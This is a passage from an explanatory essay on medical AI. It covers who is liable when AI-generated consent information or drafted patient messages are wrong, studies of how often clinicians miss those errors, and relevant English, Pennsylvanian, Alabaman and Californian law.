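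The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* also distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. This distinction supports holding manufacturers liable for defects, as with other tools. It gives less support to broad protection from liability for physicians, since professionals normally answer for how they choose and use their tools. Doctors also have an interest in both demands, which would preserve their authority over AI and reduce their legal exposure. That does not make the demands wrong, but it is a reason to examine them carefully.

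### How companies and hospitals respond

Developers most often reply that their products only advise. Smith, Birchley and Ives quote an IBM consultant who said that Watson, the company's system for recommending cancer treatments, "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". TPP said much the same about QRISK2. Some companies write this into their contracts, and Bettelheim reports that a licence that left final medical decisions to doctors protected one developer in an Alabama lawsuit.

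This reply is weak when a company sells a product by advertising abilities that doctors lack. Lawton and colleagues identify a related difficulty for developers. If the law treated an AI system as a member of the clinical team, a developer might object to holding it to the standard of a reasonable clinician. That objection would imply that the system's advice was worse than a clinician's, and few hospitals would want to use it.

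Developers have a better argument when the error depends on facts they do not have, such as the technique Jane's surgeon plans to use. It is also unreasonable to demand software that never makes mistakes. Smith, Birchley and Ives accept that this demand would hold AI to a higher standard than clinicians, and that patients might lose useful systems if developers waited for perfection.

AdvaMed, the American trade group for device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring after release that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Matching the burden to the risk seems sensible, but a faulty product can look low-risk. QRISK2 is a calculator that displays one percentage, and routine checks after release might have revealed its fault years earlier. FDA rules would not cover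 every system anyway, because the agency oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device.

According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well AI systems perform, because opaque systems make flaws hard to identify. That argument is reasonable for flaws inside the model, but a hospital can see things the developer cannot, such as how many transcripts go unread.

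The dispute has sharpened as companies offer AI agents that can act with less supervision. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff" between health systems and the companies building the most advanced models. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports his view that the two sides disagree about who will control the agents and who will be responsible for them. Anderson said that health care providers in most US states remain liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Hospitals also fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose private patient information.

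If responsibility follows control, a company that insists on controlling what its agent does inside a hospital should accept liability for it, and a hospital that wants full control should expect to pay for more of the errors. There are early signs that some companies will accept a share of the liability. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, and Anderson said the state was considering shared liability.

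### Could shared responsibility leave nobody answerable?

Doctors, hospitals and developers can each make a reasonable case that someone else should pay. A patient could therefore find that nobody will help, even though all of them are partly responsible. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* warns of "an accountability vacuum" and gives the example of an AI triage tool that labels chest pain as non-urgent before the patient has a heart attack. It finds no clear legal answer as to who is responsible. Char, Shah and Magnus had a similar worry about the loss of personal responsibility.

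More than one company can also help build the software. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that accountability depends partly on how to divide responsibility when several parties build a system and how to prove fault inside an opaque model. QRISK2 had a developer and a separate company that integrated it. Four public bodies took part in the response, and about 2,600 practices had patients to review. NHS England's scheme paid the practices for some of their work and offered patients a review, but did not compensate them. Patients who had missed out on treatment could talk to their GP but had no obvious place to take a claim.

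Smith, Birchley and Ives would decide each party's share of responsibility by examining the incident afterwards, ideally using criteria the parties had agreed before the system was used. They reject the idea that clinicians could blame the AI whenever something goes wrong. Their proposal seems fair to the parties, but the examination could take a long time, and a patient should not have to wait for a hospital and a software company to settle their dispute.

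The law could avoid much of this delay by deciding separately who deals with the patient and who finally pays. The 2018 vehicles act does this by having the insurer pay first. The hospital could do the same for a consent app, since it chose the app and employs the surgeon, and Jane knows how to reach it. If the wrong failure rate harmed her, the hospital would explain the error and compensate her, then try to recover the money from whoever caused it. The developer would pay if the app had dropped the time period from a correct figure. If the figure came from the list the hospital's own gynaecologist had approved, the hospital would bear the cost itself.

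## Whether clinicians catch the errors they are asked to catch

Jane would be better off with the right failure rate before her operation than with compensation after a wrong one harms her, though it still matters who would compensate her. Most of the arrangements described so far protect patients only if a clinician notices the mistake. Several research teams have tested whether clinicians do, by giving them wrong output and counting how often they accepted it.

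### How often the information is wrong

Tests of consent information tend to grade its quality rather than count the risks it leaves out. Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, asked four chatbots for everything a patient would need to know before consenting to each of six cancer operations. Three surgeons scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. For describing risks, Grok 3 averaged 4.9 out of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.7, and GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 3.7 each. All four scored lower for explaining what would happen without surgery. GPT-4's answers also wrongly implied that an operation on the lower stomach involves the oesophagus, and Grok's wrongly included a "rectal feeding tube" after removal of the oesophagus. These scores are hard to turn into an error rate, since an answer could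 leave out one serious complication and still score well.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies, mostly of GPT-4 and older models. In one study, radiation oncologists examined GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports a newer study in which Dartmouth researchers tested six commercial models on 146,000 real conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The drafts were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The researchers measured how closely each draft resembled what a physician would write, not how dangerous it was to the patient.

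More exact counts exist for clinical notes written by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the record. Checking a note is similar to checking a drafted message to a patient, because the clinician reads fluent text and decides whether to sign it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians checked 356 notes of their own visits in the summer of 2024. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5%, and, in 5.3%, an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

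Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Many of the failures concerned allergies and medication. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A panel of AI models tried to refute each suspected error. Two clinicians then checked 33 of the errors the panel had not refuted and upheld 32. One of the clinicians also thought that nine of the suspected errors the panel had rejected were real, so the true rate may be higher.

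More recent systems still omit information. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro in which 2 of 100 clinical summaries contained invented content and 25 left something out. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested a tool that lists likely omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians, working separately, agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of 25 summaries.

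All these rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues told the same AI reviewer to be lenient instead of strict in accepting suspected errors, the share it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes they sampled had a failure. Clinicians disagree too. In the test of *OmitEHR*, at least one clinician thought that 141 of the listed omissions mattered, but both thought so for only 71. Jane's "less than 1%" is true of the first year in some studies, so a reviewer who excuses anything defensible would pass it, but one who asks what Jane needs to know would not.

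### What physicians missed in drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested detection directly in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 practising primary care physicians a simulated inbox with 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts were wrong:

- one misspelled the name of a drug;
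- one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
- one failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages missed, on average, 66.6% of the drafts that contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one corrected them all. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the wrong drafts without any edits. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

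For each wrong draft, at least 65% of the physicians missed the error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that monitors how much its doctors change the drafts could therefore be reassured by edits that only improved the tone. An unedited draft is also poor evidence of carelessness. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited, but they found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they assessed.

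The simulation was small, and the two-thirds figure partly depends on which four errors the researchers chose. The physicians may have been less careful because no real patient was at risk, though knowing that researchers were watching could have made them more careful. Physicians in real clinics can also ignore a draft, which removes its errors. In one live pilot that Hu and colleagues describe, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts at first, and used only 2.6% with little or no editing. The drafts that clinicians keep are probably better than average, but the errors left in them may be more convincing.

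Human review has worked much better on notes made by speech recognition. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a doctor who took part in the conversation already knows what the note should contain. Transcription errors can also look absurd. In a test of orthodontic dictation, one system turned an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into a minimum of ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice that, whereas a chatbot's errors are usually in sentences that sound sensible. Jane's surgeon knows the operation but was not part of her conversation with the app, and so has only some of the advantage of a doctor checking their own dictation.

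One physician caught all four of Biro's errors, so it was possible to catch them. The legal protection proposed earlier depends on whether a competent physician could have found the error in the time available, so many of the others might not have qualified for it. It may be fair to hold physicians responsible for missing such errors, but a hospital cannot base its safety planning on physicians finding every error they are able to find.

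### Omissions and false statements

Researchers often expect omissions to be harder to find than false statements because, as O'Kane and colleagues explain, the reader has to recognise what is missing. Jane's printed transcript never mentions ectopic pregnancy, so it contains no false statement about it for the surgeon to notice. To catch the omission, the surgeon would have to compare the transcript with a list of risks, either from memory or on paper.

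The two kinds of error also differ in severity. In the largest sentence-level count that O'Kane and colleagues cite, omissions affected 3.45% of transcript sentences, while invented content appeared in 1.47% of note sentences. But 44% of the invented sentences could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. A reviewer who looked only for omissions would miss many of the worst errors.

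AI reviewers are much worse at catching missing facts than added or altered ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate clinical notes and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or changing one fact. They measured how often an AI judge scored the flawed copy below the original, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when a fact had been added or changed, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when one had been removed.

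Rewording the request to the judges did not solve the problem, but it helped to have the AI first list the facts in the conversation and then look for each one in the note. This replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with a series of questions that have definite answers. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions, so it still missed most of them, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of the accurate notes. The checklist of topics proposed for Jane's app uses the same idea, and a human reader could use it too.

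It is less certain that people also miss omissions more often than factual errors. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's test caught both at roughly the same rate, and suggest that the gap may be characteristic of machines. Biro's test had only four wrong drafts, too few to settle the question. The physicians also did badly on both kinds of error. Only five of the 20 noticed that the draft about the sick child had overlooked ketoacidosis.

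### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. Holm and colleagues distinguish two forms in medicine, in which a clinician either follows wrong advice or fails to act because the system did not prompt them. Jane's surgeon would show the first form by repeating "less than 1%" to her, and the second by not mentioning ectopic pregnancy because the app had not listed it. Heavy workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system make the bias more likely.

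A system can earn this trust by usually being right. Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study that built up trust on purpose. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Seniority therefore helped, but a wrong suggestion can still mislead a senior surgeon whom a hospital relies on to catch the app's mistakes.

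Citing sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but gave up 23 right ones.

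When physicians started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. The result still matters for consent apps, because the approved list of failure rates described earlier would give every figure a source, and a surgeon who sees a reputable study beside a figure may not ask whether the study matches the planned operation.

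*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports results that look much more reassuring, but they don't show how often pathologists would reject a wrong suggestion, which is what Biro and colleagues measured for messages. When pathologists examined lung tissue with an AI aid, accuracy fell in only 0.6% of 5,264 readings, while 9.1% changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one. The 0.6% is a share of all readings, including those in which the aid was right and there was nothing to catch, so it measures how much harm remained when pathologists used a good system.

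### Training, warnings and forced checks

If automation bias came mainly from ignorance about AI, training would remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the others.

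Physicians given unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians given flawed advice also had the correct diagnosis as their first choice 18 percentage points less often. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases with errors, reasoning scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors.

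The result shows that physicians can be misled even when they are free to ignore the machine, and that a large problem remains after a course of this length. It does not show that training is useless, because every physician in the trial was trained and untrained physicians might have done worse.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning. 72 trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and all of them received three wrong recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating produced by three other language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

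This is the most encouraging result on prevention, and a hospital could copy the method cheaply. But the traffic light works only if the other models detect the error. The judges Fox and colleagues tested were poor at detecting missing facts, so a light might well stay green over a transcript that never mentions ectopic pregnancy. The surgeon could then be less careful than without the light.

Explaining the machine's reasoning does not reliably help clinicians catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

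Another approach is to withhold the AI's uncertain predictions from clinicians. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this. On cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians diagnosed 63% correctly on their own and 53% with the AI's predictions. Withholding uncertain predictions brought accuracy back to 62%, but clinicians then missed more patients who had the condition. A consent app that omits an uncertain risk could create a similar problem if the surgeon takes the omission to mean there is nothing to discuss.

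Forced checks do not prevent every error, though they sound stronger than warnings because clinicians cannot skip them. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, which in effect included two such checks, physicians had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's and then judge its sources one by one. Physicians still abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where the AI was wrong but seemed to have support. The experiment had no group without these steps, so the checks may have prevented other errors.

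### How many errors reach patients

The number of errors that reach patients depends on three things:

**errors reaching patients = messages × error rate × share of errors missed**

Suppose clinicians review and send 1,000 AI-drafted replies. If 7% of the drafts are dangerous, as in the oncology test of GPT-4, and reviewers miss two-thirds of them, as in Biro's simulation, about 47 patients will receive a dangerous reply.

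This is an illustration rather than a forecast. The 7% figure comes from an older model and fictional cancer patients. The two-thirds figure comes from four errors in a simulated inbox, not all of which were dangerous. Most other experiments on automation bias tested diagnosis, so their percentages may not apply to checking information for patients.

The table shows how the result changes if systems improve and reviewers become more or less watchful. The 1% error rate and the 90% miss rate are assumptions.

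| Situation, per 1,000 replies sent | Error rate | Share missed | Errors caught | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 drafts, reviewers as in Biro's simulation | 7% | 67% | 23 | 47 |
| GPT-4 drafts, reviewers as good as those checking speech recognition | 7% | 12% | 62 | 8 |
| Better system, reviewers as in Biro's simulation | 1% | 67% | 3 | 7 |
| Better system, less watchful reviewers | 1% | 90% | 1 | 9 |
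| Better system, no review | 1% | 100% | 0 | 10 |

Less watchful reviewers cancel some of the gain from a better system, but the effect is limited in this example because reviewers already miss two-thirds of errors. Even if they missed every error, only 50% more would reach patients. A system that makes more than a third fewer errors would therefore still leave patients better off.

Complacency would do more harm at a hospital with careful reviewers than at one whose reviewers already miss most errors. If reviewers who miss 12% of errors stopped paying attention altogether, about eight times as many errors would get through, and the system would have to make 88% fewer errors to compensate.

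The share missed also includes errors in transcripts that nobody reads. In the Boston study of AMIE, clinicians reported having no chance to review the documents for 27% of the surveyed visits. If clinicians also left 27% of a consent app's transcripts unread, and missed two-thirds of the errors in the rest, about 76% of all errors would be missed.

As systems improve, the errors that remain may also be harder to find. A developer can easily eliminate misspelled drug names, but a failure rate given without a time period may remain through several updates because it looks correct. The share of errors that reviewers miss would then rise even if they were as careful as before.

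Software often repeats an error, which gives reviewers more than one chance to catch it. Suppose an app gives the same bare failure rate for sterilisation to ten patients with ten different surgeons, and each surgeon has a one-in-three chance of noticing the problem. The chance that all ten miss it is about 2% (two-thirds to the tenth power). One surgeon who notices and reports it could protect every later patient. This calculation assumes that the surgeons' mistakes are independent. If they all learned that sterilisation is more than 99% effective, they may all accept the figure. Errors in the QRISK2 calculator persisted for about seven years although thousands of GPs were using it.

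### What review costs

Hospitals buy drafting tools largely to save clinicians' time, but careful review takes up some of the time saved. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians in a New York University study replied about 20 seconds faster with a draft, and that reviewing and editing might offset the gain. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that a large health system in New York generated drafts for every message, although 80% of the messages never received a reply. At those rates, drafts would save 400 seconds on the 20 replies sent for every 100 messages, and clinicians would lose all of that time if they spent five seconds looking at each of the 80 unneeded drafts.

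Other measurements gave broadly similar results. In one trial summarised by Hu and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. In another pilot, the times did not change, but clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. That relief has some value, but it could come partly from checking less, which none of these measurements can rule out.

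Thorough editing takes time. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the Dartmouth researchers also found that drafted messages could add editing work.

As errors become rarer, finding each one takes more time. If a physician spends one minute checking each of 1,000 replies, the work takes almost 17 hours. In the first row of the table, this review catches 23 errors, at about 43 minutes each. With the better system and the less watchful reviewers, it catches one. A hospital might gladly spend 17 hours of a physician's time to find a child with ketoacidosis, but probably not to correct a misspelled word. As systems improve, the hospital may do better to have physicians read the riskiest messages closely, check a random sample of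 the rest, and use the time saved to test the software.

Jane's surgeon may find it easier to ask her what she thinks the ten-year risk is, as proposed earlier, than to check the machine's output. The experiments on drafts and diagnoses tested how well clinicians judge a machine's output, so they don't show how many errors a surgeon would find by questioning the patient instead.

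## What courts and statutes decide

If a patient sues over a wrong risk figure, the court will mostly apply rules that are older than language models. It will ask who owed the patient the information, whether that person took reasonable care to provide it, and whether the right information would have changed what happened. A clinician who overlooks an error in an app's transcript has therefore not necessarily broken the law, and a patient who received a wrong figure does not necessarily have a claim.

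### What a misinformed patient must prove

Suppose Jane has her operation and four years later has an ectopic pregnancy. She remembers that the operation fails less than 1% of the time, assumes she cannot be pregnant, and ignores the pain until her fallopian tube ruptures and she needs emergency surgery. To win a negligence claim in England, she must prove that the defendant had a duty to tell her about the risk, that the defendant did not take reasonable care to do so, and that she would have avoided the injury if she had been given the right information.

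Under *Montgomery*, the doctor clearly has a duty to tell patients about material risks. Breach depends on whether the ten-year failure rate and the danger of ectopic pregnancy were material, which the court decides for itself.

Using an approved product would help the surgeon only up to a point. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that doctors act reasonably, on the face of it, when they rely on a system that a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed. They must still heed the limits in the instructions and the individual patient's circumstances. Berz writes about diagnosis, where courts largely defer to responsible medical opinion. In a dispute about disclosure, an endorsement would show that Jane's surgeon chose a sensible tool, but not that Jane learned what she needed to know.

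Causation is often the hardest thing to prove, because the patient has to show what she would have done if she had been properly informed. The House of Lords relaxed this requirement in *Chester v Afshar* (2004). A surgeon had not warned Carole Chester of a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage from spinal surgery. She could say that, if warned, she would not have had the surgery when she did, but she could not say that she would never have had it. The judges found in her favour by three votes to two.

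Jane has better evidence than most claimants, because she told the app she was unsure about going through with the operation. The transcript could help her prove that a better answer would have changed her mind. The hospital would reply that a woman who accepted a risk of just under 1% would also have accepted a risk of 1.85%.

Jane could argue instead that she would have had the operation anyway but would have recognised the danger sooner. The Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument in *Thake v Maurice* (1986). A surgeon had not warned a couple that a vasectomy occasionally reverses itself, and the wife did not realise she was pregnant until it was too late for an abortion. The app listed unintended pregnancy among the risks of Jane's operation, so this argument would rest mainly on the missing warning about ectopic pregnancy.

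If Jane had given birth to a healthy child instead, an English court would not make anyone pay for the child's upbringing. She could recover damages for the pregnancy and birth, plus a fixed sum for losing the chance to limit the size of her family. The House of Lords set that sum at £15,000 in 2003.

Missing records can also affect a claim. Berz describes *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), in which the court judged the claimant's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the judge drew no such inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. A hospital with a duty to keep an app's records would therefore take a legal risk by deleting them. Without such a gap in the evidence, Berz thinks pointing to the error will seldom be enough for a patient, since even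 well-tested systems sometimes make mistakes.

### *Shinal v. Toms* and the law that replaced it

English law lets a surgeon share the work of informing a patient. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused to allow this in *Shinal v. Toms* (2017).

*Delegation of Physician Responsibility in Obtaining Informed Consent* (2018) describes the case of Megan Shinal, whose benign brain tumour had grown back and threatened her eyesight and a carotid artery. In November 2007 she had a 20-minute consultation with a neurosurgeon, Steven Toms, who testified that they discussed two approaches. Removing the whole tumour offered the best chance of long-term survival, while removing part of it was safer in the short term but would probably let it grow back. Shinal agreed to surgery without choosing an approach.

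Shinal later asked Toms's physician assistant about scarring, radiation and the incision, and she signed the consent form after meeting with the assistant. During the operation Toms perforated the artery, which caused a haemorrhage, a stroke, brain injury and partial blindness. Shinal testified that she remembered hearing only about the risks of coma and death, and that she would have chosen the safer approach if she had known about it.

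The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider information given by any qualified person assisting Toms. The jury found for Toms, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Kramer and Tran (2017), in *Seismic Shift in Pennsylvania Medical Malpractice Informed Consent Cases*, quote its holding that informed consent requires "a back-and-forth, face-to-face exchange" between physician and patient. The court reasoned that without this exchange, the physician cannot be confident that the patient understands.

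Toms had argued that consent depends on what information the patient receives, not on who conveys it. A hospital could make the same argument for a consent app, since on this view an accurate chatbot would be as good as a surgeon. But Toms's own testimony counted against him, because he had said of the patient's understanding, "I have to hear it, I have to know it". A surgeon who only reads a transcript doesn't hear the patient and may know little about what the patient understood.

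Justice Baer dissented. According to the AMA's *Informed-consent ruling may have “far-reaching, negative impact”*, he observed that the state's statute made physicians responsible for obtaining consent but did not require them to convey all the information themselves. He would have let doctors delegate the conversation while remaining liable for it, which is close to what Allen and colleagues propose for apps.

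Pennsylvania had already changed its law when Allen and colleagues cited *Shinal* as an obstacle to delegation. The Pennsylvania Medical Society (2021), which campaigned for the change, announced that physicians could again delegate obtaining consent. The amended *Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error (MCARE) Act* (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 2021) lets them delegate this to a "qualified practitioner". The term covers other physicians (including trainees), physician assistants, nurse practitioners, midwives and certain registered nurses. The practitioner must know the patient's condition and the procedure, and work with the physician or under their supervision. A patient can still insist that the physician obtain consent personally.

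A chatbot isn't on this list. It could explain the operation to Jane, but her surgeon could not rely on its explanation as the act lets a surgeon rely on a nurse's. A hospital lawyer might point out that, under the act, consent is informed if the patient "has been given" a description of the procedure, its risks and its alternatives, with no mention of who gives it. This is Toms's argument again, and it would probably fail, because legislators who listed the people who may take over the task are unlikely to have meant to include software without mentioning it.

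The hospital might not have to pay even if it had chosen the app. In *Valles v. Albert Einstein Medical Center* (2002), an earlier Pennsylvania decision quoted by the law firm Post & Schell, the court held that a medical facility is not vicariously liable when a physician fails to obtain informed consent, because the facility does not control how the physician obtains it. That reasoning looks much weaker when the hospital sends every patient a link to the same app. However, the amended section on informed consent does not make hospitals liable, so Jane would have to persuade a court that her case differs from *Valles*.

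### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

The Alabama Supreme Court decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a lawsuit over a heart-screening programme, on 26 May 2023. A licence helped to protect the developer, but the overall result was mixed. The opinion, available on FindLaw, begins with a family's fear of an inherited disease.

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. His father had died at 56 of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic had a licence to use a screening programme of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a Texas company.

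Clinic staff carried out the tests and sent the measurements to Texas. HeartWise's staff entered them into its software, which used built-in criteria to label each result "normal" or "abnormal". No independent doctor checked the report before it went back to the clinic. The report gave a normal result for an ultrasound of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. According to a footnote in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images themselves before Sampson died.

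In September a nurse practitioner reviewed the report with him. His mother, who was there, testified that the nurse in effect told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued the developer, the clinic and both doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them before trial, and the Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling.

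| Defendant | Negligence claim | Fraud claim |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise, the developer | Fails | Can go ahead |
| Isaac Health, the clinic | Can go ahead | Fails |
| Nixon and Saylor, the doctors | Can go ahead | None made |

The court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors because the trial judge should not have dismissed those claims when these defendants had never asked for it. The court did not find the clinic or the doctors negligent.

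HeartWise relied on its licensing agreement, under which the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". It compared its software to an X-ray, a tool whose results a doctor interprets. Alicia Sampson replied by citing an earlier Alabama case in which a child died of an electric shock from a hotel vending machine. The distributor owed the child a duty because it had contracted to keep the machine safe and could foresee that someone might be hurt if it did not. She argued that HeartWise could likewise foresee that a mistake in its report would harm a patient.

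The court agreed that a material mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient. It used the licence to decide which mistakes were HeartWise's responsibility. HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and use accurate criteria in its software, while the doctors had to interpret scans, diagnose disease and decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The widow had accused HeartWise of failures of interpretation and diagnosis, which were the doctors' work.

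The claim also failed for reasons other than the licence. The plaintiff had not alleged that HeartWise entered data wrongly or used inaccurate criteria, and she had no evidence that it did. Nor had she alleged that the programme was badly designed. Her own cardiologist testified that it suited people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29, adding, "I'm not criticizing HeartWise". The negligence she described also concerned medical care, which Alabama regulates under a malpractice statute that she conceded did not apply to HeartWise.

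HeartWise's advertising caused it more difficulty. A company brochure claimed that its assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The fraud claim concerned similar statements on its website, which the family had apparently read together before booking. The court thought a fair-minded person could conclude that the website had helped persuade Sampson to go. In Alabama, even an innocent false statement counts as fraud if the other person acts on it. The court did not decide whether the statements were false or led to his death, because HeartWise had not raised those points before the trial judge.

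The fraud claim against the clinic failed because Sampson was already there for his appointment when he saw its sign and brochures, and no evidence suggested that he would have left if he hadn't seen them.

A clause about final decisions may not protect a developer from every claim. If an app tells Jane something false about her operation, her claim concerns the software's content, which is closer to the inaccurate criteria that the court treated as HeartWise's responsibility. A developer that sells its app as a reliable guide to surgery might also have to defend that promise. But Jane's lawyer would have to allege in the complaint that the app was wrong, and an expert would have to testify to it.

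### California's notice and the reviewer who removes it

California's Assembly Bill 3030 regulates AI-written messages to patients and has been in force since 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). A hospital, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to communicate about a patient's health must include a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024). The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay on display throughout an online chat. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

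The law requires no notice if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The FPF's *Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities* welcomes the law's provision for human involvement in patient communication. The exemption makes sense if the reviewer has really checked the message, because a person has then supervised the machine's work.

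But California's law does not define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum review time and does not require the reviewer to check figures against a source or look for missing risks. A physician who only glances at a draft could claim the same exemption as one who corrects it line by line. In the simulated inbox described earlier, physicians read the drafts but missed two-thirds of those with errors. Under the law, patients might have received such messages with no sign that AI had written them.

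The reviewing clinician is in a worse position than the wording of AB 3030 suggests, because the law does not deal with liability for errors and ordinary malpractice law therefore applies. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a natural person can practise medicine in the state, and that doctors who use AI must still meet the standard of care, which is the skill and care of reasonably careful doctors in similar circumstances. Once a clinician has reviewed a message and the AI notice has been removed, the patient will naturally assume that the clinician wrote it, so the clinician would struggle to argue in court that the patient should have been wary of AI-generated advice.

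The organisation could also breach the notice requirement if reviewers skim, because a message that a reviewer approves without reading is not exempt and must carry a notice. Physicians who violate the law answer to the state's medical boards, while hospitals and clinics answer to the authorities that license them. A hospital could reduce both risks by keeping the notice even on reviewed messages. It could also rely on the notice alone, because AB 3030 does not require review.

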